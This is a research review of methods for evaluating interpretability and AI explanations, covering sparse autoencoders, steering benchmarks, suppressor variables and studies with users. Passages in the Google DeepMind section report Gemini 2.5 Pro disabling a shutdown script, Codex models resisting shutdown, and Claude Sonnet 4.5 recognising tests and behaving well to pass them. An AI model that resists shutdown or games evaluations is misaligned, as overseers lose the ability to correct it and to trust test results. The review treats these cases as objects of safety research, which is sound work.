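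The randomisation test is therefore better for flagging suspect methods than for ranking them. An edge detector should fail it, but a method can also fail because the task was too simple, or pass because its output is mostly noise.

The same idea has been useful for language models, with similar disputes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to about 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A popular automated score measures how well a second language model can label each feature and then use the label to recognise where it is active. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The random copies' features mostly responded to one or a few particular words, which made them easy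 to label, while features deep in the trained models were less tied to single words.

As with the digits, a good score for a random network may be correct. Heap and colleagues suggest that such a network may preserve structure already present in the text, which the autoencoder then describes correctly. But the score can't support a claim about what the model learned. On most measures that use labelled concepts, however, *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders trained on a real model did significantly better than those trained on a random one. Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret, because even ordinary probes are much less accurate on random models.

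### Data with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by designing tasks for which they know the right explanation in advance. Yona and Greenfeld designed their tasks so that they knew which object each model had to use. This works only if the model solves the task as intended. Their digit and shape models were 99% accurate, which would have been very unlikely if the models had not used the intended objects. In a harder task with pairs of photographs, accuracy was only about 77%, so the model may sometimes have used the wrong photograph, and a map that showed this faithfully would look wrong.

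In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover known features from artificial activations. They built the activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A researcher who measured only the variation explained would have thought all four were doing fairly well.

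When every feature was equally common, however, the best type recovered 99.9%. One change to the artificial data cut its score by more than half, so testing against a known answer is useful only to the extent that the artificial data resemble real data. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also tested real language models. They compared normal autoencoders with versions whose key parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and came similarly close on other standard measures.

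Researchers can also use known answers to test the metrics. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a way to do this for explanations in ordinary language. Researchers edit a language model to create one version that treats Berlin as the capital of France and another that treats London as the capital. Both versions should answer "no" to the same question about the capital, but for different reasons. Each version's reason is unfaithful to the other version, so a good metric should prefer the reason that matches the version being tested. The method works only if the edit changed what the model relies on, not just what it outputs. Researchers can extend the same approach to auditing by training models to have a hidden behaviour.

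### A useful input that predicts nothing

All these tests assume that researchers know what a correct explanation would be. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the field hasn't settled this even for very simple models. Their argument relies on suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being related to the thing predicted.

For example, suppose a hospital weighs patients in their wheelchairs. Let z be the patient's weight and d the weight of the chair, and assume that the two are independent. The model receives two inputs:

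x₁ = z + d (the reading on the scale)

x₂ = d (the weight of the chair)

The perfect model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = z, where x₁ is the reading, x₂ is the chair's weight and z is the patient's weight. For a 70 kg patient in a 15 kg chair, the reading is 85 kg and the model subtracts 15. The inputs have coefficients of 1 and −1, so an attribution method based on coefficients will rate them as equally influential, even though the chair's weight is unrelated to the patient's.

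An engineer looking for bugs sees that the model relies heavily on the chair's weight. She knows that a chair's weight can't predict a patient's, concludes that the model has learned a spurious correlation, and deletes x₂. If patients' weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg and chairs' weights 5 kg, the best linear model using only the scale reading will have a typical error of about 4.7 kg, whereas the original model had none.

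A doctor sees the weight of −1 and wrongly concludes that patients in heavier wheelchairs tend to be lighter. Haufe and colleagues give a more realistic case. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who saw a large negative weight on age might conclude that older patients were at lower risk, when the risk was the same at every age.

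The tests described above wouldn't prevent either mistake. Removing x₂ makes the model's predictions worse, even after retraining, so the attribution would pass a removal test. It is faithful in the sense that the model does subtract x₂. The engineer and the doctor go wrong because they treat the weight as an answer to a different question.

| Question about the chair's weight | Correct answer |
|---|---|
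| Does the model need this input? | Yes |
| Does it reveal anything about the patient's weight by itself? | No |
| If a nurse records the chair as 1 kg too heavy, does the output change? | Yes, it falls by 1 kg |
| If the patient moves to a chair that is 1 kg heavier, does the output change? | No, because the scale reading also rises by 1 kg |

In the last two rows, the nurse's error and the new chair both change x₂, but only the new chair also changes x₁. A removal test resembles the nurse's error, so the doctor can't learn from it what would happen if something in the world changed.

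Another method, Pattern, relates the model's output to each input separately. It gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, which is what the doctor needs. But an engineer who took the 0 to mean that the model didn't use x₂ would delete x₂ and break the model. Neither set of scores is correct for both people.

Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to define the question mathematically before they design a method to answer it. At present, they argue, some methods have no standard of correctness apart from their own output. Under their proposal, researchers would start with what stakeholders need to know, turn that into a formal problem, design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want goals to come before methods, but Haufe and colleagues show more precisely what goes wrong when methods come first.

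They overreach by claiming that the main uses of explanations, including model diagnosis, require an input to count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. They acknowledge that a developer may want to know every input the model uses so that she can remove the ones it doesn't use. She would need a method that doesn't ignore suppressors.

They also concede that nobody can formally prove that a formal problem captures what a stakeholder meant. They recommend checking this with interviews and panels, so even this highly mathematical approach to evaluation has to start by consulting people.

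### When an explanation needs to be faithful

User-centred researchers reply that a faithful explanation may be useless. A printout of every weight in a neural network is perfectly faithful, but no doctor could use it. Haufe and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations didn't improve people's performance as evidence that human biases make user studies a poor way to validate explanations. The same studies could equally show that the explanations didn't help. The second reading matters more to a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, whatever the reason the explanations didn't help.

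Whether faithfulness is necessary or sufficient depends on the claim.

| Claim about an explanation | Is faithfulness necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| It shows which inputs the model relies on | Yes | Yes, for the kinds of input and change tested |
| It helps doctors make better decisions | No | No |
| It lets a regulator see whether a model uses race | Yes | No, the regulator also has to understand it |
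| It helps an engineer repair a model | Not strictly | No |
| It shows which factors are related to a disease | No | No |

A functional test could settle only the claim in the first row, because that claim is only about the model. The second row follows from the punctuation example and the printout. In the engineer's case, an unfaithful explanation could still happen to help, since she can test the repair directly, though bad hints waste her time. In the last row, a true statement about a disease remains true whatever the model does, and the suppressor example shows that a faithful attribution can suggest a false statement about the disease.

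The case for faithfulness is strongest in the third row, where the user has no other way to find out that the explanation is wrong. A doctor eventually learns whether the patient had pneumonia, but a regulator who receives the misleading bail explanation may never learn that the model used race.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that researchers shouldn't demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find an input for which it is wrong. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A hospital could then accept a method for adult chest X-rays, where it is reliable, and reject it for children's.

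A faithfulness check before a user study can also help researchers understand why explanations fail to improve decisions. In the second fraud study, for example, the explanations may have misdescribed the model, or the analysts may have had no use for an accurate description. The first problem calls for a different method and the second for a different kind of help. A removal test on the same explanations would take none of the analysts' time and would give researchers some idea of which problem they have.

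## The case for judging interpretability by what it lets people do

An explanation can pass a removal test without changing how anyone builds or uses a model. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field lacks good evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods. They propose judging work by its actionability, the degree to which an insight about a model leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

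Their proposal responds to a common doubt about the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that success stories are increasing fast, but that interpretability researchers are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that their methods beat the alternatives without much extra effort.

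### What makes research actionable

Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that people make in response to an insight and would not have made otherwise. If a developer would have retrained a faulty model anyway, a paper that located the fault gets no credit for the retraining. The condition resembles incremental utility, except that the outcome is a decision instead of a score.

They grade work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely someone specifies the action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to a full specification with implementation details. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action achieves something useful. A 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which described some layers of a language model as a kind of lookup memory, ranks low on both because it recommended nothing specific. But it helped inspire model editing, in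 which researchers change what a model has stored by altering its weights. Several editing methods rank high on both dimensions, while other proposals are concrete but untested.

The definition is hard to apply strictly. To show what interpretability could do for deployment, Orgad and colleagues cite a system that matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost by passing a question to another model when the first answer looked unreliable. They acknowledge in an appendix that this system used a separate scoring function and did not directly use an interpretability technique. The saving shows that the action is valuable, but researchers would still have to show that an interpretability method can support it better than the scoring function does.

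### Who acts, and what they need

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to name their audience, as do Suresh and colleagues, who mapped stakeholders, goals and tasks. Orgad and colleagues' list is shorter and pairs each audience with an action and the kind of output that would support it.

| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; methods for changing behaviour |
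| Engineers who deploy models | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Check the model's reasoning; improve a workflow | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A simple rationale, or controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

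The criteria for judging a method depend on the action it is meant to support. For domain experts and end users, Orgad and colleagues ask whether explanations improve people's performance, make sense to them, and stay stable when the input changes slightly. The fraud studies and medical trials measured the first of these.

A developer who uses an interpretability method to change a model wants evidence that the method beats standard alternatives, correctly identifies the parts of the model that cause the behaviour, works on other models and inputs, and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. For example, changing a neuron that controls the sentiment of a product review should alter the review's tone but not its facts.

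The comparison with standard alternatives is the most important of the four. Orgad and colleagues criticize researchers for "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another. The best of these methods may still be worse than telling the model what to do in its prompt, or fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples).

A developer who changes a model to make it refuse dangerous requests cares about how the model behaves afterward. A test of that behavior does not fit neatly into Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation. Like functionally grounded evaluation, it needs no human participants, but it measures the result the intended user wants.

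It leaves out the work of the developer, who has to choose which part of the model to change and by how much, and notice when the change goes wrong. According to Orgad and colleagues, this usually requires a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised software. Most methods also require direct access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models may not have. A method that beats prompting on a benchmark could therefore work less well than prompting for a team that doesn't know how to use the method.

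The policy criterion is the least developed. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to make monitoring and fixing AI systems cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment, and to produce results that non-experts can follow. But they say nobody has found a reliable way to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when its weights are public. Without one, a regulator can hardly apply the criterion to the most important claims, those that a model contains no such mechanism.

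### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the kind of comparison Orgad and colleagues call for. They tested methods for steering and detection on versions of the open model Gemma 2 with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Steering meant getting the model to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Detection meant telling from the model's activations whether a text contained the concept. The researchers took the concepts from existing labels for sparse autoencoder features, using 500 for each task at each of two layers per model.

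For each concept, the group assembled 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, mostly using a second language model. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so a full set cost under one cent. The detection test also included difficult negative examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, one might mention a bank that lends money.

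In the steering test, the model answered general instructions while the researchers intervened. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. Suppose a developer asks for a poem about autumn and gets a fluent essay on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its ratings of 2, 0 and 2 have an ordinary average of 1.33 but an AxBench score of 0. If the answer had partly followed the instruction, its ratings would have been 2, 1 and 2, and its score 1.5. This penalty is sensible because strong steering can force a concept into an answer while ruining the rest of it.

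One baseline was prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. Others were full fine-tuning and two cheaper versions, including LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The simplest interpretability method, difference-in-means, uses the labelled examples to find a direction w in the model's activations:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

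To steer the model, the researcher adds αw to each activation h, where α sets the strength. To detect the concept, she measures how closely each activation aligns with w and takes the highest value across the text.

Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. The only interpretability method competitive with them was ReFT-r1, the group's own method, which learns a single direction for both steering and detection from labelled examples. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. Sparse autoencoders did worse at both tasks than ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, which are simpler methods that read a model's activations.

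Wu and colleagues wanted a more realistic test than earlier ones, which had covered few methods on a small scale. AxBench has long answers and a wide range of concepts, but it doesn't meet Orgad and colleagues' own checklist, which asks for large models and non-synthetic data. Its task also differs from many real ones. Developers rarely want every answer to mention a bridge. They more often want to stop a behaviour, and to keep it stopped when users try to talk the model out of its restrictions. Wu and colleagues name such "jailbreaks" as a weakness of prompting and fine-tuning, but none of the three ratings measures resistance to them, so prompting might not be the best method for that task.

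An average over thousands of concepts can also hide a particular use for which a method works well. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which a sparse autoencoder helped stop a model from writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) in code. No other method tested did better on one measure without doing worse on another.

### What has changed since AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders. Language models had written the feature labels, and a mislabelled feature will fail to produce the concept its label names. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", and in most of them, they labelled it "baseball". They discarded tags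 with fewer than 50 posts and features that a separate score predicted would steer poorly, then kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but still did worse than prompting. This is good evidence that some features can steer well, but weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders would help a developer, because she needs a feature for her particular concept and cannot choose from the 50 best matches. The new labels also remove much of the method's appeal, which is finding concepts without labelled data. Anyone with enough tagged posts could use them to compute a difference-in-means direction directly.

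Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting may be an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection has some force if the aim is to learn whether a sparse autoencoder has found real structure in the model, but a developer choosing a tool has no reason to discount prompting because it is easy to use.

### The pragmatic programme at Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions from their own disappointments. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they announced that they had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now choose problems they think matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and measure progress with "proxy tasks".

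The term "proxy task" usually means a simpler task for study participants, such as forward simulation. Nanda's team uses it for a measurable stand-in for a safety aim, which need not involve participants. For example, the aim might be to stop future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can study those models yet, so the proxy task is to suppress the behaviour in a current model. In another of the team's examples, researchers look for a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model.

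Google DeepMind suggests checking a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make the researchers believe they had made progress on the real aim. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends checking regularly for ways in which success on the task could fail to reflect progress on the aim.

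The team's work on sparse autoencoders shows why it wanted such tasks. In 2024, it measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations with only a few features active. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on other tasks. They had expected classifiers built on sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a person. The team decided that this use did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

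It also recommends trying simple methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never had to examine the model's internals. But the organisation Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt, so the diagnosis may not apply to other models.

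### An audit before release

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In Anthropic's usual tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Researchers led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic derived a steering vector for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting it from the model's activations raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for testing methods on concrete safety problems. The case has unusually high ecological validity because a developer's own staff used the method on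 a model they were about to release. The usual alternatives were weak. More realistic test scenarios might have helped, but they are hard to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model.

The 8% figure doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Google DeepMind calls current alignment tests highly contrived, and the steering only partly removed the problem. Subtracting the vector could also have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal, if the vector contained something related to misbehaviour. The team doubts this happened but thinks it is important to check. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would show how much of the rise came from disturbing the model at all. This control would be similar to the placebo explanations in the second fraud study.

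Picking whichever vector produced the most misbehaviour would also make the misbehaviour rate meaningless. According to Google DeepMind, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without making it blackmail anyone in the test scenarios. The team says researchers should choose a vector by how well it suppresses test awareness, without considering the misbehaviour rate.

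The case therefore supports the modest conclusion that the 0% result could not be trusted, which is still valuable to an auditor. Orgad and colleagues place Anthropic's analysis among their best examples of actionable work. By their strict definition, though, the analysis is actionable only if it led Anthropic to make a decision it would not otherwise have made, and measuring a higher rate is not itself a decision.

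### The defence of curiosity

Lindsey's project began with a question rather than a proxy task. According to Google DeepMind, someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. Researchers on another project in his group spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They had something to test only once they had found this direction, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak.

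*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to Nanda's programme with the history of the telescope. Around 1600, glassmakers in Venice ground lenses for spectacles, which Bau treats as pragmatic science at its best. In 1609, Galileo improved the new spyglass from threefold to about twentyfold magnification. He showed the Venetian Senate ships still hours from being visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the instrument at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because people now have a second example of intelligence they can take apart.

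One successful example cannot show how often curiosity leads to useful results. When a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing the great scientific dispute of his day, Bau agreed and said he did not mean to recommend "idle random musings". Practical work also contributed, since Galileo needed good lenses.

Orgad and colleagues take Bau's point to be that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. A reader who replied to Google DeepMind's post made this argument more directly, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have described the practical effects of their theories before they had the theories. But Bau also argues that questions about thinking and meaning deserve study even if the answers have no practical use. Better forecasts of usefulness would weaken the first argument but not this one.

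Some researchers still aim to understand a network completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists this "ambitious" approach and the pragmatic one among six current orientations in research on model internals. Google DeepMind considers full reverse engineering far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations imperfectly, and networks can compensate when a researcher disables a part, which makes it hard to tell what the part did. The team accepts that ambitious work could succeed with more time and wants it to continue alongside other approaches.

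The team also concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. It would still move the next researcher towards practical work, because it expects too many people to choose basic science for its appeal. That expectation is an impression, and the team admits that it is hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse engineering is. The team also prefers practical work because it wants results within about ten years, and it feels urgency because it thinks AGI could arrive in two to five years.

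### Whether basic research needs the same test

Orgad and colleagues concede much to Bau. They call exploratory research imperative and say that work need not lead to action immediately or in every case. They want actionability to be a common criterion, and in their checklist they ask researchers to test a proposed action themselves "where possible".

Even so, a test of near-term usefulness has the wrong scope for a paper that claims only to describe how a model works. Geva and colleagues' paper would have scored poorly on such a test in 2021, before others built editing methods on it. If reviewers had required a practical use, they might have rejected a paper that Orgad and colleagues now credit with leading to several applications.

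Basic research still needs a test, and checking its predictions is more suitable than asking whether it is useful. Lee and colleagues require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, whether or not anyone has a use for them. For exploratory work, Google DeepMind accepts a similar check, in which the researcher predicts what a particular intervention will do and then tries it. If she claims that a component stores a certain fact, she can predict how the model's answers will change when she alters that component. Her claim can fail this test, and she doesn't need to show that the change is useful.

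Orgad and colleagues have one argument for applying the practical test to basic work as well, which is that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour and not a quirk of the analysis. It is some evidence, but steering changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour while the researchers still had only a very incomplete understanding of why. Failing the test is no more conclusive, because a feature may represent a concept accurately even if a one-line prompt produces the same behaviour with less effort.

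Usefulness is a fairer test of a whole line of research over many years than of a single paper. A funder could trace which editing or auditing methods depended on earlier basic findings, and compare the value of those methods with the cost of all the basic work, including the projects that produced nothing useful. The test for a single paper should depend on what the paper claims. If it claims that its method will help developers control models, it should compare the method with prompting and fine-tuning.

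## Whether stand-in tasks and participants predict results with real users

A developer can compare steering with prompting by running both on the model she uses. Comparing explanations for doctors is harder because it requires doctors as participants, so researchers often use an easier task, participants who are easier to recruit, or software that simulates participants. These substitutes are useful only if they lead researchers to choose the same method as they would after a study with the intended users.

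### What a stand-in has to preserve

A stand-in has to preserve direction (whether a method beats no explanation) and ranking (which method helps most), but its scores can differ from those of real users. The figures below are invented.

| What participants see | Online workers: outputs guessed correctly | Medical students: model errors caught | Doctors: model errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 35% | 50% |
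| Written rules | 85% | 30% | 45% |
| Highlighted inputs | 78% | 37% | 52% |
| Similar past cases | 70% | 43% | 58% |

The students score 15 points below the doctors in every row, but a hospital that relied on their results would still choose the right method. The online workers' scores put the three methods in the reverse of the doctors' order. A hospital that relied on those scores would choose the written rules, even though doctors score lower with them than with no explanation.

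Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which a stand-in is certain to rank two methods correctly. They wrote it for language models that imitate people, but it applies to any substitute. Let r be a method's real score and e the stand-in's error, meaning its score minus r. The stand-in ranks methods i and j correctly if

|eᵢ − eⱼ| < |rᵢ − rⱼ|

The students' error is −15 for every method, so the left side is zero. For the written rules and the similar cases, the online workers' errors are 40 and 12, which differ by 28 points, more than the real gap of 13. The ranking can still be right when the condition fails, because unequal errors can also exaggerate a real gap. Stand-ins are riskier for comparing methods of similar quality, because even a small difference in errors can reverse a small real gap.

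Researchers can't check the condition without scores from real users doing real tasks, so the evidence has to come from studies that tested both the stand-in and the real task or participants, or something close to them.

### Predicting the AI and making a decision

In the best-known comparison of tasks, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75% of the time.

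The AI gave two kinds of explanation. Participants who received explanations saw one kind for half of the photographs and the other kind for the rest. An inductive explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and left participants to draw their own conclusion. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

In the proxy experiment, 183 participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendations, and 18 had no help.

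| Measure | Predicting the AI: inductive | Predicting the AI: deductive | Deciding: inductive | Deciding: deductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI's explanation or recommendation was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Accuracy overall | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |

The last two figures are calculated from participants' accuracy when the AI was right (78% and 81%) and when it was wrong.

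Participants trusted and preferred the inductive AI when they had to predict its decisions, and the deductive AI when they had to decide for themselves. In the decision task, they liked the deductive explanations better but noticed the AI's mistakes more often with the inductive ones, so preference did not reliably indicate performance there either. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and found the same main results.

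Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because of attention. Participants in the proxy task had to study the AI's explanation to predict its output, while those in the decision task could skip it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the proxy task found the deductive explanations more mentally demanding. The researchers suspect that people in the decision task avoided that effort by relying on the AI, and perhaps considered it more competent because its explanations looked harder.

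A third study gives this idea some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them attend to the explanations. Eight preferred the inductive AI, as most people in the proxy task had. But if preferences were evenly split, a sample of eleven would show a split at least this uneven nearly a quarter of the time. None of the three studies measured attention directly. The two online experiments also differed in other ways. Participants in the proxy task knew the true fat content and received $2 instead of $5.

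The evidence against proxy tasks is weaker for performance than for preference. The proxy task suggested that the two explanations were equally good, and overall accuracy in the decision task didn't differ significantly between them either. The proxy task missed a 15-point difference in how well people handled the AI's mistakes, but it didn't reverse any ranking of performance. It also had no group without explanations, so it couldn't show whether proxy tasks correctly predict if explanations help or hurt performance.

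Both online experiments used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the study compares tasks, not participants. People who judged the food without help answered a yes-or-no question correctly 46% of the time, about as good as guessing. A dietitian would have had more knowledge to check the AI against and might have used the explanations differently.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) defends forward simulation as a minimal requirement, arguing that an explanation is unlikely to improve people's decisions in practice if it can't help them predict the AI in a controlled test where they have no other knowledge to draw on. This is a reasonable argument for using the task to reject methods, but not for choosing among those that pass. The task could also wrongly reject a method when its users already see the AI's output. For example, similar past cases might help a doctor judge whether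 a model's diagnosis is plausible, even if they wouldn't help her predict it.

### An algorithm in place of the participant

A cheaper test keeps the participants' task but replaces the participants with an algorithm. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) calls these tests SimEvals. Researchers train the algorithm on the information a study participant would see, along with the correct answer to the participant's question, and then test it on new examples. If it does better with one explanation than with another, the first contains more usable information for that question.

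Chen and colleagues tried three uses. In forward simulation, the algorithm predicted the model's output. In counterfactual reasoning, it predicted whether the output would rise if a particular input increased. In the third, it had to detect a fault in the model's training data, where the average age had replaced the real ages of some high earners. They compared the results with an earlier study of forward simulation and with new studies of the other two, which had 20 online workers per condition.

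| Use | Information provided | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM (a model simple enough to read directly) | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
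| Data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | The model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithm identified the explanations that helped people most in all three cases. It also showed that the best method depends on the task, since LIME ranked first in the first two comparisons but was of little use in the third. Its finer rankings are less reliable. In counterfactual reasoning, the order of the bottom three conditions was reversed for people, although none of those differences was significant. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on significant gaps between the algorithm's scores.

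An algorithm's score measures whether an explanation contains useful information more than whether people benefit from it. With SHAP, the algorithm found the data fault every time, while people given the same information were right about two thirds of the time. A low score is a reason to doubt an explanation, but a doctor may bring knowledge that the algorithm lacks. Chen and colleagues present SimEvals as a way to choose explanations for a user study, not as a replacement for one. Forward simulation is itself a proxy task, and online workers looked for the data faults that data scientists would normally look for. The agreement in the table therefore mostly shows that an algorithm's score can predict results from other stand-in tasks and participants.

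Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, compared SimEvals with professional users. For each condition in the second fraud study, they trained a separate algorithm on 1,000 of the study's transactions and tested it on the 500 that the analysts had reviewed in that condition. They scored it by the same measure, the share of possible revenue lost through mistakes.

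| Information provided | Algorithm's loss (90% interval) | Analysts' loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |
| With TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
| With TreeSHAP | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| With LIME | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |

The analysts' loss with the score alone is slightly higher than the 8.9% in the original study, perhaps because the two groups processed the data differently.

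Martin and colleagues found no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone, as the original study had found for the analysts. They treat this as initial evidence for SimEvals but acknowledge that their sample limited statistical power. The intervals are so wide that the matching results are only weak evidence. Suppose an explanation does help, and each of two independent studies has a 30% chance of detecting the benefit. Both will miss it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and their results would then appear to agree.

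The estimates agree only in part. LIME came last for both the algorithm and the analysts. But compared with having the score alone, the algorithm lost less with two of the three explanations, while the analysts lost more with all three. On individual orders, the algorithm's outputs predicted the analysts' decisions only about as well as the fraud model's score did, so there is little sign that the algorithm reasoned as the analysts do.

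### Experts, students and online workers

Much of what researchers know about explanations comes from studies of people who were not the intended users. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on saliency maps, reports that at least 61.8% of them used lay people and 8.8% used domain experts. Whether this matters depends on how much the task relies on knowledge that experts have and lay people lack.

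The clearest favourable result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. All saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI's quality score, and half also saw a heatmap of where the AI suspected a defect. Senoner and colleagues then gave the same task to online workers. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faultless products and accuracy on defective ones.

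| Participants | Score only | Score and heatmap | Gain (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 factory workers | 88.6% | 96.3% | 7.7 points |
| 288 online workers | 81.4% | 87.6% | 6.3 points |

The online workers were less accurate than the factory workers but gained about as much from the heatmap. Both groups also became better at overruling the AI's mistakes. The published standard errors imply that the factory workers' gain could be anywhere from about 4 points smaller to 7 points larger than the online workers', so there is good evidence that the heatmap helped both groups, but not that it helped them equally. The online sample was also selective, because only 430 of the 861 people who started finished in time, passed a tutorial and showed no obvious misbehaviour. Of those 430, 142 did the task without AI.

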